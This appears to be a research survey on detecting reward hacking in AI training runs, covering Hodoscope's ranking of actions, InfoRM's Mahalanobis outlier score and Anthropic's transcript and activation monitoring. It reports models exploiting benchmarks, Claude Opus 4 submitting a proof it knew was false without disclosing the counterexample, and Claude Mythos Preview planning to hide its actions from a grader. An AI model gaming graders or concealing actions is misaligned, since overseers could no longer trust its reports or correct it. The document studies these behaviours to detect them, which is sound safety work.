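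Examples found with Hodoscope can also help AI judges, though not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions. The chance that the judge rated a random cheating transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest transcripts, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86% without the examples. The examples may have led it to overlook other kinds of cheating.

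### How much reading Hodoscope saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in the order of the ranked list, before reaching the first confirmed exploit. The table gives averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions:

| Test | Share of the group's actions that were exploits | Hodoscope | Same list without comparing groups | Random order |
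|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore reached the first exploit 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. In Commit0 and SWE-bench, starting with the densest parts of the target group's map did almost as well, so most of the advantage there didn't depend on comparing groups. Comparing groups made a large difference only in ImpossibleBench. Spreading the selection evenly over the map, regardless of density, did worse than random reading in all three tests.

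A conventional outlier detector also did poorly. Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN, a clustering method, to the other groups and ranked the target group's actions by how badly they matched those clusters. It needed 4, 20 and 87 actions in the three tests, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. It treated one-off oddities and repeated exploits alike, whereas Hodoscope looks for places where the target group is dense and the others are sparse.

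The gain is smaller if reviewers read past the first exploit. The top 20 actions on Hodoscope's list contained an average of 5.6 exploits in Commit0, 1.2 in ImpossibleBench and 1.3 in SWE-bench. Based on the exploit rates in the table, that is about 1.6, 5 and 2 times as many as 20 randomly chosen actions would contain. Hodoscope is designed to move on to other parts of the map after finding one cluster, so it is better for discovering different behaviours than for collecting every example of one.

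These figures come from fixed rules that recognised exploits automatically, without human reviewers. In SWE-bench, for example, any use of git log or a similar command counted as a hit, whether or not a person would have noticed it. The measurement also covered only the group that contained the known exploit. A reviewer who didn't know where to look in Commit0 would have to read 15 actions just to see the top item for each of its 15 models. In the case studies, the researchers did inspect the maps, and each discovery took them less than 10 minutes and at most 12 actions.

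Running the tool on 11,855 actions from the SWE-bench test cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. Cheaper models from 2024 worked about as well, reaching the first exploit after 2 to 4 actions.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Hodoscope makes its map from descriptions of behaviour, while Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers using a reward model's internal representations. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. Training pushes this representation to keep information that predicts which answer people prefer and to discard the rest, so a long answer and a short one with the same useful content should end up close together.

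Miao and colleagues take answers from the language model before reinforcement learning as the reference. They measure how far a new answer is from these with the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the new answer's representation, μ is the average representation of the reference answers, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference representations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how their variation in different directions is related. Because the formula divides by the usual variation, a small difference from the average in a direction where answers rarely differ can count for more than a large difference in a direction where they often do.

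Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The table compares two answers with the average:

| | Difference in the first number | Difference in the second number | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Chance of a reference answer this far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 13.5% |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0004% |

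Answer B is closer by ordinary distance but far more unusual. If the reference answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probabilities in the last column. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. They call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability and use it to track how severe reward hacking has become.

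They tested the idea with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly on three sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition or failing to address the question. In all twelve combinations of model and prompt set, the hacked answers were much further from the reference than the other answers. With ordinary distance, the two groups overlapped heavily. When training used a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so reviewers might be able to use it to decide when to start reading. The agent in the previous section approached that problem by comparing outputs from different steps.

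The plots of the distances show the separation but not what share of flagged answers are hacks, which depends on how common hacking is. If 100 of 10,000 answers are hacks and the method flags all of them, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers will add about 99 false alarms, about half of the reviewers' list. There could be more false alarms in practice, because the researchers removed unusual reference answers to make the rest fit a normal distribution. This made the reference group look more uniform than it was, so an ordinary answer can more easily appear unusual.

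GPT-4's labels also cover only the problems described in its instructions, so it would probably label an outlier showing a new kind of hack as a normal answer. A real improvement in the model's writing could also count as an outlier. The method depends on the compressed representation, since outliers inside an ordinary reward model didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers.

Because the reference comes from before training, a hack can remain an outlier even when it appears in most of the outputs. But the representation contains only what the reward model has learned about human preferences. If annotators consistently liked confident wrong answers, the reward model's training would do little to preserve the information that distinguishes them from correct ones.

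### How Anthropic reviews training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how the company reviewed a sample of behaviour from various stages of reinforcement learning. It used Clio, which summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and Docent, which searches transcripts for behaviour that a user describes in ordinary language. Docent therefore helps most when reviewers already have a question, while reviewers can use Clio's groups to find things they hadn't thought to ask about.

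The review found reward hacking, along with training tasks that Anthropic had made impossible by accident. One task asked Claude Opus 4 to prove, for all real numbers x, y and z, that

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

If all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 0, so the statement is false. The model found this counterexample in its reasoning and considered telling the user. It then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the counterexample.

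Advantage probably wouldn't have led a reviewer to this episode. Every honest attempt at an impossible proof fails, so in group-based training they all have zero advantage, and a value function would learn to predict the failure. A reviewer could find the fault by reading the reasoning, or by looking for tasks that the model never solves.

Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the review how it chose the sample or how many episodes its staff read. The findings show that this kind of inspection can uncover real faults, but not whether the tools found more than random reading would have.

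The model had written down its doubts about the proof, which made the fault easy to recognise. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal the problem. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode involving Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. The model's internal activity showed it working out how to hide its actions from the grader, but its written reasoning didn't mention this. A tool that reads only the written reasoning would miss the plan, though the actions might still look unusual.

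Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. It also covers cases where the model was aware of the grader without putting this into words. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model adds red-teaming of the training monitors, which tests whether bad behaviour can get past them.

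This kind of monitoring often relies on features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept such as concealment. Features don't measure rarity or prediction error, so they can detect common behaviour. For example, if half of an agent's transcripts involve hiding a shortcut from the grader, that behaviour is neither rare nor surprising, but a feature for concealment could still be active in every one of those transcripts. The feature could also be active when an agent is only reading a story about a liar, so a person still has to look at the transcript. Researchers can monitor only the concepts for which they have found a feature.

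Reviewers can bring back the problem of common faults if they use a feature to select a fixed share of transcripts. If they inspect the 1% where the feature is most active, they will get 100 out of 10,000 whether the run contains no concealment or 5,000 cases of it. They could instead set the threshold at the level that only 1% of an earlier model's transcripts exceeded. If 3,000 of the new model's 10,000 transcripts then exceeded it, reviewers would know from the count alone that something had changed, and they could start finding out what by reading a random sample of the 3,000.
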